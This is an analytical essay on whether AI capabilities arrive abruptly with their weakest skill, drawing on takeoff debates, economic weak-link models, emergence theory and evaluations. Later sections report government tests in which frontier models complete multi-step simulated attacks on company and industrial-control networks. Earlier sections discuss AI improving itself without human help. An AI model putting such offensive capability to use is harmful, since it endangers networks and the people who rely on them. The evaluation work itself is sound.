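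Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this kind of reasoning in an online debate in September 2021. He pointed to the sharp market falls that month over the Chinese property company Evergrande, whose troubles he had read about weeks earlier. The many investors in financial markets had strong incentives to act early, but they still reacted late and abruptly. He saw no reason to expect more foresight from investors in AI.

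AI Impacts also considers a threshold specific to AI, the point where machines overtake people. Because people do so much of the world's work, going from slightly worse than a person to slightly better might release an enormous amount of value at once. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks, so there are many small thresholds instead of a single large one. This reply works less well for jobs whose tasks can't be separated, which are the jobs the weakest-skill argument is about.

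### Is a nearly complete system nearly as useful?

The 2021 debate was mainly about this question. Yudkowsky's opponent was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had set out his view in a 2018 essay on how fast AI will take off. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, joined part of the debate.

Christiano expects that before any AI system has an enormous effect on the world, a slightly worse one will have a slightly smaller effect. Most technologies combine many small innovations and work tolerably well without some of them. He put this as a forecast that the world economy will double over a four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year.

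Yudkowsky answered that a system with 95% of the necessary technology might have less than 10% of the effect. He argued that chimpanzees share most of their brain design with humans, but no chimpanzee can drive a car, even at ten times the human accident rate. He also argued that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Both sides use the comparison between chimpanzees and humans to support their view. Christiano argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the abilities that make humans so powerful, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. AI Impacts makes a similar point about evolution. Yudkowsky argues that the small biological difference between the two species shows that a small change in design can enable many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

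Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most clearly about missing skills when discussing GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky thought it had few uses because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which he considered almost worthless economically. Christiano thought GPT-3's general lack of intelligence mattered far more than its failure to cover every case. If Christiano was right, GPT-3 would have been of limited use even with its last missing skill.

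Yudkowsky added that such cars would work and produce large gains in a city built so that they were the only traffic, with fences and gates around them. He thought legal and political barriers to building cities would prevent this. But the example shows that changing the surroundings can lower the minimum in the first premise, so an incomplete system can become adequate without acquiring another skill.

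Cotra mentioned uses of incomplete systems that did not require new cities. Google was already using machine learning to share work among its AI chips, and programmers were starting to automate routine code with OpenAI's Codex. She expected large gains in fields such as chip design and logistics, where regulation and customers are less of an obstacle.

Both sides could be right about different jobs. If AI does 90% of a job in negligible time and people do the rest at their old speed, the job takes a tenth as long. At 99%, it takes a hundredth as long. A nearly complete system is therefore very valuable if people can take over the remaining tasks, though those tasks still limit the gain considerably. But if the remaining 1% consists of emergencies on the road that leave no time to hand control to a person, the other 99% may be worth little.

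The same issue affects forecasts about the whole economy. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation*, from a blog series on how radically AI could change the world this century, concedes that automating "almost everything" could be very different from automating everything. People could still do some tasks without slowing everything else down, but only a small set. In an economic model by Jones and Tonetti, such "weak links" make growth accelerate remarkably slowly, even when machines do most tasks.

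### Jumps with and without a last piece

Some arguments for a sudden change in AI don't depend on a last missing skill. Yudkowsky also used the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases a certain average number of new ones. A reactor that starts with 1,000 neutrons will almost certainly have none left after 10,000 generations if the average is 0.999, but will have about 22 million if it is 1.001. In his analogy, self-improving AI could pass a similar threshold, where each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to keep the process going.

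A chain reaction of self-improvement is comparable to the formation of the giant component in a random graph, which no single vertex can delay. Because no single missing skill delays the chain reaction either, evidence for a self-improvement threshold would not be evidence that a capability arrives only with its last missing skill.

Cotra suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky differed over how long an AI system would need to improve itself to an extreme level without human help. A weak system could never do it. As systems improved, Yudkowsky expected a sudden change from "never" to a fairly short time, whereas Christiano expected the time to be long at first and then shorten steadily. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement. He also thought that people and AI working together would most likely make faster progress than AI alone, for the same reason that drivers benefit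 from computer navigation.

They also discussed Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano estimated that its successor AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then revised this to about ten. He attributed the jump to a large company entering a field that had seen little investment, where individuals and small teams had done most of the work. He expected far more competition on the way to AGI, and therefore smaller jumps. On this view, a sudden advance in a skill is most likely where few people have been working on it.

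The debate is also confused by different ideas of what counts as a jump. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which presents remarks by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, describes the key disagreement as whether early AGI will improve mainly through existing systems or through new ones with much steeper improvement curves. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. In that sense, a skill that appears suddenly during training counts as a jump only if the finished system is also far better than its predecessor.

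### Will AI skills stay uneven?

The second premise, that AI skills develop unevenly, has become a subject of its own. Researchers call AI abilities "jagged" when a system does well at some tasks and badly at others that seem equally hard to people. The term comes from a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner described a shop that Anthropic's model Claude had run for the company's employees. Claude chose the stock, set prices and took orders, but it also sold metal objects at a loss and sometimes told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

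Toner, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives four reasons to expect such unevenness to last:

- **Checking results.** Developers can train models intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to check a business strategy, whose results may take years to appear.
- **Supplying context.** A programming project is already text that a model can read. A colleague who manages university finances has to deal with several awkward computer systems and outdated instructions, and needs to know whom to ask for an exception.
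- **Hostile users.** A scientist's assistant works with people who want it to succeed. A system on the open web or in military use faces people who are trying to make it fail.
- **Physical work.** Robots can already do some kinds of materials research, but other laboratories depend on people who build and adjust equipment by hand. Even advice given over a video call may draw on decades of such experience.

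Toner thinks AI could remain uneven and still eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could cause severe disruption before then. She doubts that it is useful to plan around a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can take over any job a person does remotely. Such a system may eventually exist, but other AI systems may transform the economy first. Until one exists, people could keep working with AI and make up for its weaknesses.

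She therefore accepts the second premise but doubts that the arrival of the whole capability will be the event that matters. The more unevenly skills develop, the more impressive the final system will be in some respects, but the longer people will have to find uses for the strong skills, and adapt to each one, before the weakest is ready.

Recent history gives a reason to doubt that any particular gap in AI's skills will last. In 2021, language models could not reliably do arithmetic and wrote only short pieces of code. By 2025, they could write and test programs with little supervision. Most of AI's progress after 2021 was in things it did not already do well, so it is reasonable to expect it to keep gaining new skills.

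This does not contradict Toner, because gaps can close while new advances keep the remaining skills uneven. The weakest-skill argument depends on both, since the last skill has to arrive and the others have to be far ahead when it does. But the fact that earlier gaps closed is little help in predicting how long the last one will take, because the skills that arrived first may have been the easiest to train.

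Toner reports that some people expect AI, once it can automate AI research, to correct whatever it is still bad at. She allows that they may be right. However, an automated researcher would also need to tell whether its changes had worked, and the first reason she gives for lasting unevenness in AI's abilities is that many tasks offer no quick way to tell.

The dispute also affects how to define AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose scoring separate cognitive abilities. A system's overall score can depend heavily on how these scores are combined. If a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on a tenth, raising the tenth to 100 increases the average from 90 to 100 and the lowest score from 0 to 100.

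## What would a weakest-skill model of AI capability predict?

In a weakest-skill model, an AI system has a composite capability only when the weakest skill it requires is good enough. The model's predictions depend on whether each skill develops suddenly or gradually, and on how much strength in one skill can compensate for weakness in another.

### All-or-nothing skills

Suppose a capability needs m skills, a system either has a skill or lacks it, and each skill arrives at its own random time. The capability then arrives at the latest of the m times. Suppose also that the times are independent and exponential with mean 1, which means that a missing skill always has the same chance of arriving tomorrow, however long it has been missing. While j skills are missing, the average wait for the next one is 1/j, so the average total wait is

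1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

as in coupon collecting. For ten skills this is 2.93 units of time, and the last skill alone takes 1 unit, or 34% of the wait. For 1,000 skills the total is 7.49 units and the last skill takes 13% of it.

The model assumes that the capability jumps from absent to present, so it predicts only when the jump happens. When nine of ten skills are in place, the capability is still absent, and the remaining wait averages 1 unit of time, however long the first nine took.

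The share of the average wait spent on the last skill alone, after all the others have arrived, depends heavily on the distribution of arrival times. If each skill arrives at a uniformly random time before a fixed deadline, that share is a tenth for ten skills and a thousandth for 1,000. If instead the probability that a skill takes longer than t is 1/t², for t of at least 1, a few skills take extremely long, and the last one accounts for half of the average wait however many skills there are.

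Skills can also differ in difficulty. If nine skills have exponentially distributed arrival times with mean 1 and a tenth has mean 10, the hard skill arrives last in 76% of cases, and the average wait for all ten is 10.4 units, compared with 2.9 if every skill had mean 1. If all the skills depend on a common cause, such as model size, they may arrive so close together that the last comes almost immediately after the others.

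The arrival time also depends on whether the capability needs all ten skills. One that needs any eight of them arrives after 1.43 units on average, less than half the time needed for all ten.

### Skills with success rates

A language model usually applies a skill correctly in some cases and wrongly in others. Economists have a standard model for this situation, from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). For a product that requires n tasks, Kremer multiplies together the quality of the work on each task. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned in the cold.

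Quality here means the average share of the product's full value that survives a task. A quality of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins the product one time in twenty, or one who always takes 5% off its value. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples, such as a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

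Applied to an AI system, the model multiplies the success rates of the component skills. With nine skills at 0.99 and one at 0.1, the composite success rate is 0.99⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.09. Raising the weak skill to 0.9 brings the composite to 0.82. While the other nine skills stay at 0.99, the composite is about 0.91 times the weak skill's success rate, so it improves exactly as abruptly as that skill does. If the weak skill improves steadily over two years, the composite does too.

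A composite can also rise steeply when no single skill lags behind the others. If ten skills improve together from 0.9 to 0.99, their product rises from 0.35 to 0.90. With 100 skills, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 has about the same effect. Someone who measures only the composite can't tell whether one weak skill caught up or many good skills became slightly better.

The assumption of independent mistakes matters much more in the second case than in the first. If all ten skills succeed 90% of the time and fail on the same tasks, the composite also succeeds 90% of the time, but if no two fail on the same task, it never succeeds. With nine skills at 99% and one at 10%, the composite succeeds between 1% and 10% of the time, however the mistakes overlap. Raising the weak skill to 90% moves that range to between 81% and 90%, so repairing one very weak skill produces a large improvement whether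 or not the mistakes are independent.

Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot replace quality is harder to defend for AI. A skill that succeeds one time in ten has a 0.88 probability of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the system can recognise a correct result, repeated attempts raise the composite's success probability from 0.09 to 0.80 without any improvement in the skill.

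Even when a failure means starting again from the beginning, ordering the tasks well can reduce the wasted work. Kremer describes how one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. A mistake late in the process wastes more work, so the best workers should come last. In the example with one skill at 0.1, a finished product takes about 20 tasks' worth of work on average if the weak skill comes first, and about 105 if it comes last. A system with one poor skill may therefore become usable much sooner if that skill comes first.

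### When one skill can partly replace another

Between a plain average, where any strength offsets any weakness, and a strict minimum, where none does, there is a family of formulas that economists use for partial substitution. With skills s₁ to s_m, each between 0 and 1, the composite is

C = ((s₁^r + s₂^r + … + s_m^r)/m)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one skill makes up for less of another. The formula approaches the average when σ is very large and the minimum when σ is close to 0. The table applies the formula to nine skills at 0.99 and one weak skill.

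| Elasticity σ | Composite with the weak skill at 0.1 | With the weak skill at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (average) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| 0 (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product in the O-ring model, so the two always rank systems in the same order. But the geometric mean rises from 0.79 to 0.98, while the product rises from 0.09 to 0.82. How abrupt the change looks therefore depends partly on the scale.

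The number of skills matters as well. If 999 skills are at 0.99 and one is at 0.1, the formula with σ = 0.3 gives 0.91, so a single weak skill has little effect. Under the strict minimum, the composite is still 0.1. Only the strict minimum behaves like connectedness, where one isolated vertex among a million keeps the graph disconnected.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI averages ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 57% overall, although it scores 0 for storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with no such memory could still add 9 points to its overall score by scoring 90% on speed.

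*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the family of formulas above to nearly the same scores. GPT-5 gets 58 with the average, 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. Fourati then imagines a successor that scores 30 instead of 0 on memory storage, with all other scores unchanged. The average rises by only 3 points, but the geometric mean rises to about 55.

That leap depends a lot on the value substituted for zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would already be about 39. These formulas score a profile of skills using a σ that somebody has to choose. Predicting what a system can do would require estimating σ from its performance on tasks that combine the skills. Substitutes from outside the model also matter. Reynolds notes that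 current systems make up for missing memory with very long inputs and external retrieval.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists have gone further in estimating σ, though for tasks in an economy rather than skills in a machine. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 as its main value. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti argue that σ for tasks should be lower because some of that replacement comes from automating new tasks. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if computers are a poor substitute for everything else.

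Their formula implies that large gains come well before the last task is automated. Suppose all tasks are equally important, people are equally good at all of them, and machines do some of them at no cost while people move to the rest. With σ = 0.3, automating half of the tasks can raise output to at most 2.7 times its original level. Automating 90% raises the limit to 27 times, and automating 99% raises it to about 720 times. The limit disappears only when every task is automated. Part of the gain comes from workers moving to the remaining tasks, which eases the bottleneck long before those tasks are automated.

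Jones and Tonetti also show why automating a task need not cause a jump in productivity. If machines improve smoothly, firms switch to them when machines and people cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines keep improving faster than people.

In their simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, when the last weak links are automated. These figures are preliminary, and others expect much faster change. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. The forecast is higher because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists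 talk past each other*, argues that most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers comes from how seriously each group takes weak links.

Adoption can change more abruptly than output. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. Suppose there are two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the worker's time it gets. Splitting the time equally gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at quality a, the worker can spend all their time on the other and do it perfectly, so the product is a. Using the machine therefore increases the product as soon as a passes 0.25, which is half the quality the worker achieved on that task when splitting their time. The adoption is sudden, but the output is 0.25 just before and just after it. In their full model, a firm may have to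 automate several tasks together even though the machines improve smoothly.

Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find a similar pattern when the steps of a job follow one another and output depends on a strict minimum. AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain, so a firm may give it a step inside the chain even when a person would do that step better. The gain from better AI can then fall before it rises. Their data support one part of this account, that AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the neighbouring ones. A missing skill would therefore matter more in the middle of a chain than at its end.

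Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system. The attack may still need several skills, but not all the skills needed to run a financial system.

### How closely does this match the random graph?

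The hitting-time theorems concern very many interchangeable parts, whereas AI skills differ in difficulty and their number depends on how finely they are divided. Hendrycks et al. list ten broad abilities, each of which divides into narrower ones. The theorems hold with probability approaching 1 as the number of parts grows, so they guarantee nothing about ten parts. If one skill is much harder than the others, predicting when the capability appears means predicting when that skill does. The weakest-skill model may well be right in that case, but the theorems would not be the reason.

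Edges in the process also arrive in random order, whereas developers choose what to work on. In the O-ring example with nine skills at 0.99 and one at 0.1, a one-point improvement to the weak skill raises the composite about ten times as much as the same improvement to any other skill. Developers therefore have a reason to improve the weak skill first, as AI Impacts argued, and some other obstacle may then come last. Larger models also tend to improve at many things together. Both effects shorten the last wait and shift the prediction from one late skill towards many skills improving at once.

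A further condition is that the underlying network has no bottleneck. The AI counterpart of a bottleneck would be two groups of skills that each work well but can't easily exchange results, as in a system that reads charts and does algebra but often miscopies numbers between the two. Ten skills that each succeed 99% of the time would all succeed 90% of the time. If the work also needs nine handovers that each succeed 90% of the time, the overall success rate falls to 35%, a drop that can't be detected from the ten skill scores.

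One could call each handover a skill and add it to the list. The most serious difficulty is that nobody has shown that any such list is complete. For connectedness, one can prove that there are no other obstacles because the definition of a graph fixes what could go wrong. There is no comparable inventory of the ways a system with all the right skills might still fail. If every newly discovered failure counts as another missing skill, the claim that the capability arrives with its last skill becomes true by definition and no longer helps predict when the capability will arrive. The claim is testable only if the list is fixed before the capability appears.

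Connectedness is also a yes-or-no property, while most capabilities have a success rate, so the composite's success rate rises only as abruptly as that of its weakest skill. People's requirements can still create a yes-or-no outcome. If an employer needs a success rate of 80%, the system with nine skills at 0.99 becomes acceptable when its tenth passes 0.88, even if that skill improved gradually. Employers with different requirements would adopt the system at different times, so total use could still grow smoothly.

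### A random graph of skills and texts

Some theories of language models use random graphs directly. The best known is in Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). Their graph has skills on one side and short texts on the other, and each text is joined to k randomly chosen skills that a reader needs to understand it. For example, a sentence might say that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an idea of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations.

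Arora and Goyal measure understanding with multiple-choice questions about each text. Competence at a skill is the share of correct answers on texts that need it, so it is a matter of degree. They start from scaling laws rather than a model of how training works. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's size, its training data and its errors in predicting text. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the questions follow the avoidable part of those errors.

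The model's mistakes could fall on any of the texts, so even if it fails on only a tenth of them, those texts might all involve the same skills. The random edges limit this concentration because each text draws on k skills at once. The proof counts all possible pairs of a set of texts and a set of skills, and shows that with probability close to 1, no small set of texts contains most of the edges of too many skills. For example, if the model fails on a tenth of the texts and each text needs eight skills, the basic theorem implies that for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on no more than about 31% of the texts that need the skill.

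The guarantee covers most skills but not the worst ones. If 1.3% of skills failed on every text that needed them, about 10% of texts would need at least one of those skills, since 1 − 0.987⁸ is about 0.10. A model that fails on a tenth of the texts could therefore lack 130 out of 10,000 skills entirely. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that many skills may remain unlearnt, and a capability that needs every skill would be missing until the model learnt them.

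The theory's main result is that if a tenfold increase in scale halves the avoidable errors, a model is guaranteed to be at least as competent on pairs of skills after the increase as it was on single skills before. Another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. The arithmetic is similar in the O-ring model, where ten skills at 0.99 and twenty at 0.995 both give a product of about 0.90. With 10,000 skills, there are far too many groups of eight for the training data to contain, so a model that handled most of them would be combining skills in ways it was not trained on.

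In Arora and Goyal's account, competence on larger combinations of skills improves because errors become rarer across the whole collection of texts. No single skill holds back the rest, so this is not a last-obstacle mechanism. They prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale.

Later versions add different kinds of thresholds. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) joins two learned skills if they appear in the same text, and studies when the resulting graph has a giant component. As in the ordinary random graph, the giant component emerges suddenly, but its emergence doesn't depend on filling in one last missing piece.

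*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) comes closer to the weakest-skill argument. In this theory, a model learns concepts from texts and skills from concepts, and advanced skills also require certain simpler ones. If a skill needs all of its prerequisites, the model can't acquire it until it has the last of them. But this applies to each advanced skill separately, and different skills can become available at different times.

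*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) specifies that a model acquires a skill when it has learned a minimum number of the concepts associated with it. That minimum need not be all of them, so the model can acquire the skill well before it learns the last concept, as with the capability that needs any eight of ten skills. The paper also uses the G(n,p) model from the theorem on connectedness, with skills as vertices and each pair joined independently at random. An edge means that the model can combine two skills directly once it has acquired both. An isolated vertex is a skill that the model can't combine directly with any other, but it doesn't prevent the model from combining the other skills.

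## What do measurements of AI systems show?

Under the weakest-skill model, a composite capability should appear as soon as its slowest component does. Experiments on small artificial tasks come closest to testing this, because the researchers decide which components the task needs.

### Small blue triangles

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training images covered four of the eight combinations: large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property. A small blue triangle differs from every training image in at least two properties, so the model could draw one only by combining what it had learned.

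The model got rough shapes and sizes right by the fourth epoch, or pass through the training data. Colour took longer because most of the training images were red. Around the 20th epoch, the model learned to use blue in new combinations that differed from a training image in only one property, such as small blue circles. Around the 40th, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles.

Okawa and colleagues used three classifiers to estimate the probabilities that an image had the right shape, the right colour and the right size, and multiplied these to get the composite score. Once shape and size are right, this score has to follow colour. The scoring therefore partly explains why the composite seems to arrive with its last component.

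Whether the composite appeared later than its slowest component depends on which combinations we use to measure that component. If we measure colour on the small blue triangles themselves, the two appear together by construction. On the easier combinations, the model could already use blue about 20 epochs before it could draw a small blue triangle.

In another experiment, the training images included both values of every property, but the only small shapes were triangles. When prompted for a small circle, the image model drew a small triangle, and further training on some of the missing combinations did not correct this. The model had trained on circles and on small shapes but failed to combine them, and the weakest-skill model does not account for this kind of failure.

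Okawa and colleagues also describe a mathematical model in which a system acquires each missing skill with probability p at every step. After t steps, it has all n skills with probability

(1 − (1−p)^t)^n

This is the earlier model of all-or-nothing skills, with time divided into steps. For p = 0.1, at least half of runs have a single skill after 7 steps, ten skills after 26 and 100 skills after 48. For large n, the formula approaches the same double-exponential curve as the probability that a random graph is connected. Okawa and colleagues point out that the curve becomes sharper as n grows, but it does so only relative to the longer wait. The rise from 5% to 95% of runs takes about 28 steps for one skill and 38 for 100.

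The main pattern partly held for photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. Okawa and colleagues caution that their results do not transfer directly to large models.

### An artificial language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues measured components and composites separately. They trained a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on sentences from an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words fit together. In English, for example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. One of the model's tasks was to put scrambled sentences back in order, which requires both the grammar and the rules.

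The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy on the rules for which subjects, verbs and objects fit together rose from almost zero to perfect. Shortly afterwards, it suddenly became much better at unscrambling sentences that needed only the grammar and these rules. At around 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the rules for which descriptions fit which things rose gradually from about 15% to between 30% and 35%. Its ability to unscramble descriptive sentences also improved after a short delay.

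These delays change with the size of the language. Lubana and colleagues varied the number K of descriptive properties. The point at which the model began to generalise the descriptive rules moved in proportion to K^0.5, and the point at which it began to unscramble descriptive sentences moved in proportion to K^1.5. With four times as many properties, the rules (the component) therefore take twice as long and unscrambling (the composite) takes eight times as long. When they doubled the number of things the language can describe, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2 and the exponent for the rules stayed at 0.5.

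The opposite happens in a random graph, where the two hitting times coincide more reliably as the graph grows. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for the exponent of 1.5, but they suspect that the model needs extra time to learn how to apply the rules to unscrambling. This ability could be called a further component, although nobody had listed it beforehand.

They do explain the exponent of 0.5, using the giant component. In their main experiment, the language has ten classes, each with 90 things and 1,800 properties. A thing and a property become linked when the model sees them together. If the links are random, a giant component begins to form in a class at about √(90 × 1,800), or 400, links. The model can then infer that two words belong to the same class without having seen them together. The last isolated vertex, a property with no links, would typically get its first link only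 at about 13,000 links, so on this account the model starts to generalise long before then.

### Sudden learning or all-or-nothing scoring?

Large language models also show sudden improvements, but their components are harder to identify. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a score requiring an exact match can jump while the probability of each correct token, or piece of text, rises smoothly.

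Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently. If its accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. The score rises steeply even though no component is missing, as in the O-ring model with ten equal skills.

Lubana and colleagues object that some smooth scores don't reflect what the task requires. For the sum 10 + 11, one such score is based on a digit-by-digit comparison with the correct answer, 21, so 22 and 11 score the same even though 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. They also cite later studies in which continuous measures improve suddenly. In their own experiment, the training loss, a continuous measure of prediction error, drops at the same points where the other scores change.

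The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures remove some jumps but not all of them. One kind that remains appears across training runs that differ only in their random starting values. These runs can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs may then rise gradually even if each run changes abruptly. Similarly, the probability that a random graph is connected rises smoothly with the number of edges, even though a single edge completes the connection in each run.

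The best score depends on the question. Okawa and colleagues found that averaging the three properties made progress towards small blue triangles look smooth, which they consider deceptive. A red triangle is no use to someone who needs a blue one, so the product of the three scores is a better guide to whether an image will be usable. The separate scores are more useful for predicting when images will become usable, because they show colour lagging behind while the product is still close to zero.

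### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI systems on a much longer composite task, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The system must complete the steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators can count completed steps as well as completed attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead groups the steps into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone.

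In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covered an earlier result for GPT-5.5 of two in ten.

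The table adds later results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last column is calculated from the other two. In the bottom row, the calculation assumes that the average covers the two models with six and seven completed attempts.

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Average steps in incomplete attempts |
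|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 | about 18 |
| Most capable US models (July) | 28.5 | 6 and 7 | about 22 |

The count of complete attacks was zero for every model before Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 already completed half of the steps on average. Incomplete attempts also tend to get further as models improve, so the averages don't suggest that a single step stops every model.

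The O-ring model can account for much of this without assuming a missing skill. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. Completing three attempts in ten then requires a success rate of 96.3% per step, and completing six in ten requires 98.4%. Raising the success rate per step by about two percentage points would therefore double the number of complete attacks.

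However, the results do not perfectly fit the assumption that all steps are equally difficult. Under that assumption, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, should finish about 22% of its attempts. It finished none of ten, which would happen about 9% of the time. Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts, so it should have averaged about 18 steps, but it averaged 22. Both differences suggest that later steps are somewhat harder, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure.

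AISI also tests individual skills with shorter, self-contained tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), with Opus 4.6. The two performed about equally well on 70 of these tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. This suggests that success on the network depends on more than the skills tested by the short tasks.

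AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems, describes a similar pattern in its *CyScenarioBench*, where models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must carry them out in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

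High scores on individual skills do not settle the matter either. In the May results, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest of the short tasks, but its newer version failed to complete the network attack in four attempts out of ten. Small error rates or the lack of a planning skill that the short tasks do not measure could explain this. With five attempts at each of six tasks, a model that succeeds 96.3% of the time would have a perfect record about a third of the time.

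A model can complete the composite task despite a weakness on one test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the network attack once, even though it reached the most severe outcome in none of 41 tasks on a separate benchmark about software vulnerabilities. The most capable models reached that outcome in 20 tasks on average.

A second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, not in the industrial part. Someone who knew only that it had failed could easily have misidentified the skill it lacked. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

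Models also get further when they can use more computing. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the models were still improving at that limit. The simulations are easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Automated research

Research is a composite capability that AI companies are trying to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes reproducing published results as a prerequisite for original research. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in one benchmark, and fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve on it. If original research depended only on this skill, AI systems should have become capable of it at about the same time.

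Anthropic's figures suggest that the automation of its own work is rapid but incomplete. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but it does not show whether any single capability arrived abruptly or gradually. The overall share would rise gradually if many kinds of task each became possible abruptly but at different times. It would also rise gradually if AI performance on every task improved smoothly and people handed each task over when the results became good enough.

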